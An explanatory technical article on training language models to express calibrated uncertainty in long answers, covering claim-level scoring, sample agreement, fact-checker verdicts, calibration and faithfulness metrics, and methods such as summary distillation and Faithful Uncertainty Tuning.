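# Training language models to hedge long answers using their own measured uncertainty

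## How uncertainty becomes a training answer

A language model asked for a biography usually writes a fluent page in which every sentence sounds equally certain, whether or not the details are right. Several research groups have tried to change this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. They first look for weak statements in the model's own long answers. A statement may count as weak because the model contradicts it when asked the same question again, or because a fact-checker finds no support for it. They then rewrite the answers, either removing each weak statement or adding a *hedge*, wording that signals less than full certainty, such as "probably" or "I am not sure when". After training on the rewritten answers, the model produces hedged text in one pass.

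The idea began with short answers. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) worked with BlenderBot, a chatbot that often answered trivia questions confidently and wrongly. They trained a small network to predict from the chatbot's internal states whether an answer was right, and used the prediction to steer the wording. The correct share of its confident answers rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, but it gave far fewer confident answers. The steering was a separate step at answering time, and they suggested that later work might "bake in" the behaviour by retraining. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the model itself. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, each followed by GPT-3's own answer and a confidence equal to its measured accuracy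 on that type of question. Even "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence, because GPT-3 failed most two-digit multiplications. Their goal was *calibration*, which means, for example, that 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be right. They also warned that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, without having the same beliefs.

### Why each claim needs its own confidence

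A single confidence level is enough for a short answer, which is usually either right or wrong, but a long answer nearly always mixes correct and incorrect claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had annotators split biographies into *atomic claims*, each containing one piece of information, and check them against Wikipedia. Biographies written by the ChatGPT of that time averaged eight sentences and about 35 atomic claims, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported claims.

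Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, point out that "I am 60% sure" at the end of such a biography could mean either a 60% chance that everything is right or certainty that 60% of it is right. On the first reading, almost every long answer deserves a low number. If 35 claims were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, all of them would be true about one time in six. On the second, the user learns that 40% of the answer is wrong, but not which parts. Huang and colleagues propose a distribution over degrees of correctness, which describes the whole answer better but still doesn't help someone decide whether to trust the birth year.

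Scoring each sentence is a possible compromise. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train models to put a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, which avoids splitting sentences into claims and keeps the text easy to read. But a sentence that mixes true and false claims gets only one score.

### From repeated answers to a training target

The methods differ in detail but share a procedure, and an invented case shows it best. Suppose someone asks a model for a biography of the botanist Ilse Varga, and it writes:

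> Ilse Varga was a Hungarian botanist, born in Szeged in 1891. She studied alpine mosses and won the Haller Prize.

**The model answers the same question several more times.** At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. *Sampling* means picking the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt gives a somewhat different answer each time. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) sample eight answers per question in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. The example here uses ten more. The model's probabilities are not used directly because they apply to wordings rather than to claims. Lin and colleagues note that a claim that can be phrased in many ways can have a low probability in each phrasing.

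While the training data are made, a second language model, called an *auxiliary model*, usually splits the answer into atomic claims. Varga's biography yields six claims. An auxiliary model may also judge or rewrite answers.

**Scoring each claim.** One kind of score is *sample agreement*, which measures how far the repeated answers support the claim. The other is a *fact-checker verdict*. A program retrieves passages from Wikipedia or a web search, and an auxiliary model labels the claim supported or unsupported. For example, the encyclopedia might describe Varga as a lichen specialist born in Szeged in 1894 and mention no prize.

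| Claim | Samples that support it | Samples that contradict it | Samples silent on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was Hungarian | 10 | 0 | 0 | supported |
| She was a botanist | 10 | 0 | 0 | supported |
| Her birthplace was Szeged | 6 | 4 | 0 | supported |
| Her birth year was 1891 | 3 | 7 | 0 | unsupported |
| She studied alpine mosses | 9 | 0 | 1 | unsupported |
| She won the Haller Prize | 2 | 0 | 8 | unsupported |

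Turning these counts into one number takes a decision that is easy to overlook. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, subtract the share of contradicting samples from 1. They designed this for short questions, where every new answer has to name some year or other. In a long answer a sample can simply leave the matter out. No sample denies the Haller Prize, so by this count it gets a perfect 1.0, while the share of supporting samples is 0.2. Neither number is plainly the right one, since an answer may omit a true but minor fact. (Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of either.)

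A simple rule might be to keep a claim if at least 80% of the samples support it, hedge it if 40% to 80% do, and otherwise remove it or admit ignorance. If each claim has a verdict instead, the rule is to keep supported claims and hedge or remove the others.

**Rewrite the answer.** The result is the *training target*, the answer that the model will learn to reproduce. From sample agreement it could be:

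> Ilse Varga was a Hungarian botanist who studied alpine mosses. She was probably born in Szeged, but I am not sure when.

From the verdicts:

> Ilse Varga was a Hungarian botanist, born in Szeged. I am not sure when she was born, what she specialised in or whether she won any prizes.

The agreement target teaches the model to keep asserting an error about mosses, because nine in ten of its sampled answers repeat it. The verdict target removes the error, but relies on information from outside those answers. It also states the birthplace without hedging, although the samples split six to four.

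Researchers rewrite the answers in several ways. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a table to map each confidence level to a phrase. Then either a template appends the phrase to the claim or an auxiliary model works it into the sentence. Appending takes little compute and changes the original text less. Band and colleagues combine several steps into one by having an auxiliary model read all eight samples and write a single summary, with confidence statements based on how often each claim occurs.

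Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, work from verdicts. Their prompt tells the auxiliary model to replace a doubtful detail with an admission of ignorance, so that a wrong birth date becomes "I do not know when", and a second prompt joins the claims into flowing prose. To keep the text readable they limit the hedges. With $S$ supported and $N$ unsupported claims, and a desired share $\alpha$ of hedged claims, they hedge

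$$\min\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,S,\; N\right)$$

of the unsupported ones, and set $\alpha$ to 0.2. An answer with 20 supported and 10 unsupported claims thus gets five hedges, and the other five unsupported claims drop out. (Varga's three supported claims would allow less than one hedge, so the example above ignores the limit.) The rewriting can go wrong too. One of their published training targets, about the queen of Thailand, contains the words "some say she might have worked as a nurse", which turns a claim the fact-checker had rejected into a rumour.

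**Fine-tune.** *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the target. For a target of $T$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ it minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log P(t_i \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $q$ is the user's question. The loss falls as the model gives each token of the target a higher probability. It contains no examples of bad hedging, however, and a model could learn from it to sprinkle "I am not sure" anywhere.

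*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) addresses this with pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Yang and colleagues make a third version of each answer, which is wrong on purpose. It hedges supported claims and asserts unsupported ones, as in "I am not sure what Ilse Varga's profession was. She was born in 1891 and won the Haller Prize." The good rewrite ranks above the original answer and the original above the bad rewrite, which gives three pairs per question. Let $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ be the model after SFT and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. The gain of an answer $y$ is the change in its log-probability since SFT,

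$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q) - \log \pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid q).$$

With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is the average over pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\bigr).$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps the difference between the two gains to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the preferred answer's gain increases relative to the rejected answer's. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from its starting point.

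### What it costs

A fine-tuned model writes one answer, whereas without fine-tuning the first five steps would have to be run again for every user. For a biography with 35 claims and ten extra samples, the system would generate eleven long answers, make one call to split the first into claims, compare each claim with each sample (about 350 comparisons), and make another call to rewrite the answer. Zhang and colleagues report that their one-pass scores are about 20 times as fast as a method that samples for consistency.

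Fine-tuning moves the extra computation from each query to the training stage. Band and colleagues use 10,000 questions for this step and draw 80,000 answers, about as many as they would need to serve 10,000 users by sampling at every query. Yang and colleagues train on roughly 38,000 SFT examples and 24,000 DPO pairs. The two stages together take about three hours on eight A100 graphics processors, not counting the calls to GPT-4o that produce the data. Human fact-checking would be too expensive at this scale, since Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography. Sampling at every query still has the advantage of measuring uncertainty on the question at hand, whereas the fine-tuned model has to apply what it learned from other questions.

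### How to measure the result

Min and colleagues' FActScore is the share of an answer's atomic claims that a chosen source supports. For an answer $y$ with the set of claims $A_y$ and a source $C$,

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}\{C \text{ supports } a\},$$

and a model's score is the average over the prompts it does not decline. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. They are tolerable for biographies checked against Wikipedia and would be much less so for, say, political history.

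Varga's original biography scores 3 out of 6, or 50%. If hedged claims do not count, as in Yang and colleagues' variant, the verdict target scores 100%, but so does the single sentence "Ilse Varga was a botanist". The score should therefore be reported with *coverage*, which is how much correct information an answer still asserts after hedging or removal. The verdict target asserts three correct claims, while the single sentence asserts one.

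Calibration needs a number for each hedge. When Band and colleagues test biographies, they give an auxiliary model a short list of phrases with the probabilities that people attach to them, and it extends the list to other phrases. They then sort all $N$ claims into $M$ bins by stated confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\bigr|,$$

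where $\text{acc}(B_j)$ is the share of true claims in bin $j$ and $\text{conf}(B_j)$ their average stated confidence. Zero is perfect. It is also easy to reach in a useless way, as Band and colleagues note: a model that is right half the time and attaches "50% sure" to everything has an error of zero. For this reason they also plot accuracy against confidence bin by bin, where such a model shrinks to a single point.

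*Faithfulness* compares the wording with the model's own uncertainty instead of with the truth. Yona and colleagues define the *decisiveness* of a claim, $\text{dec}(a)$, as the probability that a reader would give it judging only from the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\text{conf}(a)$ for sample agreement, the faithfulness of an answer is

$$F(y) = 1 - \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \bigl|\text{dec}(a) - \text{conf}(a)\bigr|.$$

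The original biography states every claim without hedging, so each claim has a decisiveness of 1. The biography's faithfulness is 0.82 when counting contradictions and 0.67 when counting supporting samples, so any faithfulness score should be reported with its counting method.

A plain average of $F$ gives inflated scores to models whose samples mostly agree, because a model that never hedges gets its own mean confidence as its score. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bins by confidence, average $F$ within each bin and then average the bins. They call the result *conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG. A perfect score is 1. They treat 0.5 as a sign of no relation between wording and confidence, and a model that is always fully decisive does get 0.5. But a model that hedged every claim to a decisiveness of 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average and would score 0.75,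 even though its wording would also be unrelated to its confidence. In their 2024 tests, models including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra scored between 0.52 and 0.57 without special instructions. The best score after a prompt to express uncertainty was 0.70, still below the 0.75 a model would get by hedging every claim equally.

Calibration and faithfulness can come apart completely. Take two models that make ten claims each:

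| | Sample agreement | Decisiveness | True claims | ECE | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 for five claims, 0.2 for five | 0.6 for all | 5 of the first five, 1 of the others | 0 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.9 for all | 0.9 for all | 4 of 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model A is calibrated because it expresses 60% confidence in its claims and is right 60% of the time. But its wording doesn't show the reader which claims are more likely to be correct, even though its samples separate the correct claims from the incorrect ones almost perfectly. Model B's wording exactly matches how consistent its samples are. However, some of the claims it makes consistently are false, like those about the alpine mosses, and more samples from the same model would not expose the mistake.

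## What a learned hedge can mean in theory

Fine-tuning on hedged answers teaches a model to predict the scores used to choose the hedges. A learned hedge therefore describes how much the model's own answers vary if the scores come from sample agreement, or the checker's likely verdict if they come from a fact-checker. Neither is exactly the probability that the claim is true, which is what a reader who sees "probably" wants to know.

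### Three ways to count agreement

Suppose a model writes a biography of Jonas Dahl, an invented engineer, and states that he was born in Aarhus. Of ten more sampled biographies, three name Aarhus, one names Odense and six give no birthplace. There are three ways to count the agreement:

| Count | Calculation | Result | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of mention | samples that state the claim, out of all ten | 0.3 | "unlikely" |
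| Non-contradiction rate | samples that do not contradict it, out of all ten | 0.9 | "very likely" |
| Agreement among mentions | samples that state it, out of the four that name a birthplace | 0.75 | "quite likely" |

The hedges follow the scale that Eikema, Ilia and colleagues use in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They score a claim by the share of samples that do not contradict it. A sample that evades the question does not count as a contradiction, so Aarhus would score 0.9, or "very likely". If the original biography had said Odense, three samples would have contradicted it, and Odense would have scored 0.7, or "likely". The two birthplaces cannot both be right, yet their scores add up to 1.6, so a non-contradiction rate is not a probability of being true.

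The three numbers are closely related. Let $r$ be the share of samples that address the matter at all (here 0.4) and $a$ the agreement among them (0.75). Then

$$\text{mention} = r\,a, \qquad \text{non-contradiction} = 1 - r\,(1-a).$$

When a short question asks for Dahl's birthplace, nearly every sample names a place, so $r$ is close to 1 and all three counts are close to $a$. In long answers $r$ can be tiny, and the first two counts then differ widely, as they did for Ilse Varga's prize. Agreement among mentions ignores samples that leave the detail out, but in Dahl's case only four samples remain.

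*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) defines graded versions of all three. For each sample, a classifier estimates the probability $p_e$ that the sample implies the claim and the probability $p_c$ that it contradicts the claim. The graded versions are the averages of $p_e$, $1-p_c$ and $p_e/(p_e+p_c)$ over all the samples. The last only approximates agreement among mentions, because samples that don't address the claim stay in the average. If the classifier gives such a sample $p_e = 0.02$ and $p_c = 0.01$, the sample contributes 0.67.

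### Sampling error and what training makes of it

Any of these counts is an estimate. Suppose each sample supports a claim with probability $p$, independently of the others. The number of supporting samples out of $M$ then has variance $Mp(1-p)$. Dividing the number by $M$ divides its variance by $M^2$, so the estimated share $\hat p$ has the standard error

$$\text{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}.$$

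At $p = 0.6$ and $M = 10$ this is about 0.15. On the scale of Eikema and colleagues, "likely" covers the range from 0.55 to 0.70, so the typical error is as wide as the whole category. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 96 samples. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each hedge when there are ten samples:

| Hedge | Range of $\hat p$ | True $p = 0.6$ | True $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat doubtful" or weaker | up to 0.40 | 17% | 38% |
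| "Possible" | above 0.40, up to 0.55 | 20% | 25% |
| "Likely" | above 0.55, up to 0.70 | 47% | 32% |
| "Quite likely" or stronger | above 0.70 | 17% | 5% |

A claim with a true agreement of 0.6 gets the right hedge less than half the time. A claim with a true agreement of 0.5 should get "possible", but it gets "likely" more often, because "likely" covers two possible counts (six and seven out of ten) and "possible" covers only one.

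SFT on such labels teaches the model to reproduce their mixture of hedges, not to average them into one sensible hedge. If hedge $h$ appears with probability $P(h)$ in the targets for claims that look alike to the model, the expected loss is $-\sum_h P(h)\log q(h)$, where $q(h)$ is the probability the model gives to that hedge. The loss is smallest when $q = P$, so the model learns the noise too. *Greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token, then tends to show only the most common hedge. In the example, it would write "likely" for both kinds of claim, which hides both the noise and the difference between them. The damage is greater when the model cannot distinguish strong claims from weak ones. If 60% of a group of similar-looking claims carry "certain" and 40% carry "unlikely", greedy decoding prints "certain" for all of them.

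More training examples help only if they bring new samples. Eikema and colleagues draw ten answers per question and use each one as a training example and as a comparison for the other nine. Leaving an answer out of its own count avoids a bias, since every answer agrees with itself. But if four of the ten answers name Aarhus and the other six name other towns, all four get the same score of 3/9, even if that is far from the true value. This noise can average out only across questions that the model treats alike.

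### Adding hedges without changing the answers

Eikema and colleagues want the model to express its uncertainty while keeping its beliefs, meaning how often it gives each answer. Suppose the model is asked a short question, such as where Dahl was born, and answers Aarhus 60% of the time, Odense 25% and Copenhagen 15%. The relabelling procedure $f$ adds a hedge to every sampled answer, using "likely" for Aarhus, "unlikely" for Odense and "almost impossible" for Copenhagen.

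Let $Y$ be a random answer from the model, and let $n$ be a function that strips away hedges and wording and keeps only the town. Because $f$ adds nothing but a hedge, $n(f(y)) = n(y)$ for every answer $y$. So $n(f(Y))$ has the same distribution as $n(Y)$, and 60% of the training answers still name Aarhus. SFT then looks for the model $q$ that minimises

$$\text{KL}(p_f, q) = \sum_{y} p_f(y)\,\log\frac{p_f(y)}{q(y)},$$

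where $p_f$ is the distribution of the hedged answers. This divergence is zero only if $q = p_f$. A perfectly trained model would therefore name each town as often as before, now with a suitable hedge.

This matters because the hedges in the training data describe the model before training. If training changed how often the model named Aarhus, the hedges it learned would no longer describe it accurately.

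The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The samples must come from the model's full distribution. Training on greedy answers alone would teach it to name Aarhus every time.
- The rewriting must not alter the content. A template that appends "It is likely" meets this condition, but an auxiliary model that works the hedge into the sentence may not.
- The answers must keep their natural proportions. Eikema and colleagues balance their training data across ten confidence levels, which can give some answers more weight than they had in the original distribution.
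- Training must come close to the optimum and carry over to new questions. This is an empirical matter, and they did find only small shifts in the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model.

The argument doesn't cover targets that omit claims. When Yang and colleagues replace a birth date with "I do not know when", $n(f(y))$ no longer equals $n(y)$, and the model learns to give that date less often.

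Even where the argument holds, the hedges can sound strange. The model in the example still answers Copenhagen 15% of the time, and each time it labels that answer almost impossible. One published sample from a model trained this way calls it "almost impossible" that Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*. A reader would take this as evidence that Michell didn't direct it, but it means only that the model seldom gives his name.

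### When agreement tracks the truth

Keeping the answer frequencies is useful to a reader mainly if frequent answers are more often right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests this on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It measures confidence as the share of samples that give the most common answer, and accuracy as the share of questions on which that answer is correct. For base models, which have had no training as assistants, the two match well when the model answers directly, even at one billion parameters or fewer. The theoretical explanation is that pretraining uses a *proper* loss, which a model minimises by matching the true probabilities. SFT also uses a proper loss, but DPO does not, and the DPO model in the experiments was much worse calibrated than the SFT-only one. Eikema and colleagues start from SFT checkpoints that have had no preference training,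 so their agreement counts should be less affected by this problem than those of a finished chat model.

The evidence on step-by-step reasoning is mixed. The same experiments found that base models lose their calibration on mathematics when they reason before answering. But Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, analysed 685,000 long answers to scientific and mathematical questions from instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and found that agreement on the final answer was well calibrated, while token probabilities and the models' stated confidence were not. Different scoring may explain part of the conflict. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately instead of scoring only the most common answer. Both studies score one final answer per question, so neither shows how to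 treat an answer that omits a fact, such as a biography that leaves out the birthplace.

### What a fact-checker's verdict teaches

With verdicts as labels, the same loss teaches the model the probability that the checker rejects a claim, given the question and the text so far. The model can use any cue that helps predict this, so if the checker rejects 70% of the birth years in biographies of little-known people, the model may learn to hedge every such year, including those it recalls reliably. With greedy decoding and no finer cue, it hedges every claim of a type that the checker rejects 70% of the time and none of a type rejected 30% of the time. These hedges can help a reader, but they reflect the type of claim rather than the model's memory of the particular fact.

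Eikema and colleagues object that training on correctness adds new knowledge about the task and may discard the model's original beliefs, though they accept that it is valuable where users need estimates of risk. Their own method is open to a similar shortcut. After fine-tuning, the model writes its hedge without drawing any samples, so it too has to predict how far its samples would agree, and an unfamiliar name may be a good clue that they would vary. But sample agreement is a property of the model, and researchers can check the hedge against fresh samples without knowing the truth.

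### Errors that more samples do not fix

Models repeat some false claims, like the one about Varga's alpine mosses, no matter how many times they are sampled. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples per short question in addition to the greedy answer, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. They tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors of other kinds, but their self-consistent errors were about as frequent as those of smaller models or slightly more so.

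Tan and colleagues measured how well a score finds errors using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). A score based on how widely the samples' meanings spread had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low AUROC follows almost from the definition, since no correct answer can be more consistent than an error that every sample repeats. They also sampled at a low temperature, which makes answers more alike, so some of these errors might have varied under unbiased sampling. A second model often helps. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Self-consistent errors are the main argument for fact-checked targets.

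Long answers add a further problem because each token depends on the text before it, so an early mistake can make later ones almost inevitable. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, show a biography in which a model gets the person's profession wrong and invents a career to match. The model writes very similar biographies each time, but its answers vary when it is asked only about the profession. Their method therefore asks the model up to three questions about each claim, without the biography in view, and checks whether the replies contradict that claim or the ones before it. Combining this check with how often the claim is mentioned raised the average AUROC over six models from 0.833 to 0.864 on biographies, and from 0.723 to 0.740 on a wider range of topics. The separate questions catch some of the agreement forced by earlier text, but most of the ranking errors remain.

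Such questions work poorly on their own. To check the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, Bouchard and colleagues consider asking "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", which has several correct answers because she is also a comedian and a writer, while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. When they scored claims only by the consistency of the replies, even the best version reached an AUROC of just 0.62 to 0.65 on biographies.

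The judges make mistakes as well. Eikema and colleagues compared GPT-5's decisions about contradiction with their own on 100 pairs of answers and found it 92% accurate. They used GPT-5 for evaluation and a smaller classifier to build the training data. If a judge errs in 8% of comparisons in either direction, a claim that every sample supports will score 0.92 on average. With ten samples, the chance of no misjudgement is $0.92^{10}$, or 43%, so more than half of these claims would lose the label "certain". With more samples, the score settles near 0.92 rather than 1. Fact-checking models disagree at a similar rate. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o re-grade claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had checked against Wikipedia, half of them marked correct and half incorrect. The two models agreed on 89% to 92% of the claims. Splitting answers into claims was more reliable, with one error in the 410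 claims the researchers inspected by hand.

Finally, the auxiliary model that rewrites an answer can change how certain it sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, or to rewrite them for news readers and patients. One paraphrase turned lung disease from a possible explanation into the stated cause. Averaged over the four tasks, the models changed the level of certainty in 30% to 49% of their outputs, and most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Greedy decoding made the problem worse, and instructions to preserve certainty only partly reduced it.

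These rates may not apply to writing training targets, where the prompt usually asks for a particular hedge. The judgements were also somewhat subjective. Belem and colleagues used a language model to compare the texts, and it matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did, but people agreed only weakly with one another. The direction of the change still matters for training, because sampling errors make some hedges too strong and others too weak, while a rewriter that tends to drop "possibly" biases the targets towards overconfidence, and SFT will reproduce that bias.

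### How well agreement finds false claims

The most direct comparison of the three counts comes from Bouchard and colleagues. Five models, among them GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each answer had ten further samples for comparison. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest model:

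| Count | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Calibration error (ECE), biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of mention | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Non-contradiction rate | 0.63–0.73 | 0.62–0.66 | 0.16–0.61 |
| Agreement among mentions | 0.68–0.79 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.10–0.30 |

Frequency of mention ranked claims best for every model on both sets of prompts, probably because an invented detail often appears in only one sample and the others don't contradict it. The count also gives low scores to true but minor facts, but that seems to have mattered less in these data. The signal is still only moderate, since at an AUROC of 0.77 a false claim outranks a true one in almost a quarter of pairs. Bouchard and colleagues chose science and geography topics with long Wikipedia articles, and they caution that the results may not hold for obscure topics.

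Going from one comparison sample to three raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. This is consistent with the large sampling error derived above, because AUROC depends only on the order of the claims, and a rough count is often enough to rank a widely repeated claim above a rare one. Choosing between "possible" and "likely" requires a much more precise estimate.

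More elaborate counts have added little. In 2024, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues linked each claim to every sample that supports it and scored the claim by its position in the resulting network (*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*). They reported an average relative gain of 6.8% over earlier methods on a related ranking measure. In the 2026 comparison, the best network scores never beat frequency of mention by more than 0.01 in AUROC, and they did worse than it on the measure Jiang and colleagues had used.

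The choice of model affects the AUROC more than refining the count does. With only five samples and 50 biographies, Fan and colleagues used frequency of mention to get an AUROC of 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. The GPT-4o result is close to the 0.72 that Bouchard and colleagues found. On topics other than biographies, Fan and colleagues' results ranged from 0.66 to 0.79. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) adapted 19 uncertainty measures, not all of them based on sampling, to the claims in long answers. These measures also worked less well on broad topics than on biographies, and less well on long answers than on short questions.

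Agreement predicts which claims are correct well enough to make removing low-scoring claims worthwhile. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. They warn that an answer shortened this way sounds more confident than the original and does not mark the remaining errors.

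## Training on agreement among the model's own answers

Bouchard and colleagues' method of dropping low-scoring claims requires new samples for every question a user asks. In 2024 Band and colleagues trained a model to write paragraphs with confidence statements in one pass. Most later work has returned to questions with one short answer, where researchers can change a single step of the method and see the effect.

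### Summary distillation

In *summary distillation*, a small model, Llama 2 7B, learns from summaries of its own answers. *Distillation* usually means training a small model on a larger one's answers, but here the larger model only writes the summaries. Band and colleagues took 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with known answers, and had a language model turn each into a request for a paragraph. For example, a question about the book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel becomes a request to write about that book.

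The researchers used a version of Llama 2 that had not been trained as an assistant. To get usable paragraphs from it, they put eight sample requests in its prompt, each with a paragraph that GPT-4 wrote and they checked against Wikipedia. The model then wrote eight paragraphs for each training request. Claude 2 merged these into one summary, with confidence statements that reflect how many of the eight paragraphs make each claim. If six paragraphs name *Treasure Island* and one names *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the summary might give the first a 75% chance and mention the second as a possibility. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the 10,000 requests and their summaries. The training data leave out the eight paragraphs, so the model has to produce the confidence statements from the request alone.

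Claude estimates the frequencies as it reads. Shares of eight samples are multiples of 12.5%, so a confidence of 90% in a summary is rounded. Claude also decides how to treat a paragraph that omits a detail, the case in which the three counts of agreement differ most. The samples are somewhat more alike than the model's own probabilities imply, because Band and colleagues drew them at a *temperature* of 0.7. This setting raises each token's probability to the power of 1/0.7 and rescales the results. It favours the likelier tokens, so a 60–40 choice between two tokens becomes 64–36.

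Claude stood in for a reader in the test of the trained model. It received the original trivia question and the model's paragraph, was told to ignore its own knowledge, and gave a probability to each answer the paragraph suggested. Accuracy is the share of 11,313 new questions on which the most probable answer was right. The calibration error (ECE) compares that answer's probability with the accuracy.

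| Source of the paragraph | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B with ordinary paragraphs in its prompt | 61.9% | 0.381 |
| Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on its own ordinary paragraphs | 61.2% | 0.388 |
| Llama 2 7B with eight summaries in its prompt | 61.4% | 0.257 |
| Llama 2 7B after summary distillation | 61.0% | 0.166 |
| Claude's summary of eight new Llama 2 paragraphs | 63.7% | 0.112 |
| Llama 2 7B after summary distillation and reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 0.108 |

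The paragraphs in the first two rows contain no trained hedges, and Band and colleagues count them as 100% confident. The ECE in those rows is therefore the share of wrong answers, and almost any hedging would lower it. The plot of accuracy against confidence is better evidence. It shows that the distilled model used a wide range of confidence levels and that its more confident answers were more often right.

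Fine-tuning also worked better than examples in the prompt, at least for this small model. The late-2023 version of GPT-4 improved without fine-tuning. Its ECE fell from 0.212 when the prompt only asked for probabilities to 0.119 when the prompt included eight summaries of its own answers.

### What imitation left uncorrected

The distilled model was less accurate and less well calibrated than the summaries it was trained to imitate. Merging eight paragraphs raises accuracy by almost two points, since an answer that most of them share is more often right, but the distilled model did not keep that gain. The SFT loss may be one reason. It treats all tokens alike, and a percentage takes up only a few tokens in a paragraph of 150, so a wrong percentage raises the loss little more than a wrong adjective does. Even perfect imitation would have left an ECE of about 0.112, because answers that agree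 can still be wrong.

A second training stage uses reinforcement learning to address both problems. The model writes a paragraph, a stand-in reader assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct one. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11 and 0.3 gives −1.20, so the percentages now strongly affect the reward. After training on up to 40,000 further TriviaQA questions, the model performed about as well as the summaries and needed only one pass.

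Part of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the correct answers in the new training data. A comparison model trained with reinforcement learning to answer correctly, without hedging, gained 2.2 points, while the hedging model gained 3.8. Because the reward depends on whether answers are true, the final model's percentages no longer reflect only how much its own answers agree.

After this stage, the paragraph about the apple barrel gives *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15% and *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5%. It ends by expressing certainty that the tale, whichever it is, "has become beloved by generations of readers". The TriviaQA test scores only the answer to the trivia question, so it does not show whether the other confidence statements in a paragraph are sound. Band and colleagues tested that separately, on biographies.

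### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Summary distillation needs a strong model to write the summaries, and the reinforcement stage needs correct answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema et al., 2025) proposes a method that needs neither, called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). FUT aims for faithfulness rather than calibration.

The questions come from PopQA and ask for facts such as the director of a film or a person's birthplace. For each of 5,654 training questions, the model writes ten one-sentence answers, sampled from its unmodified probabilities. A small classifier compares each answer with the other nine and counts how many do not contradict it. With nine comparisons there are only ten possible scores, and these fit the nine hedges almost one to one:

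| Other answers that do not contradict it | Score | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | impossible |
| 1 | 0.11 | almost impossible |
| 2 | 0.22 | unlikely |
| 3 | 0.33 | somewhat doubtful |
| 4 | 0.44 | possible |
| 5 or 6 | 0.56 or 0.67 | likely |
| 7 | 0.78 | quite likely |
| 8 | 0.89 | very likely |
| 9 | 1 | certain |

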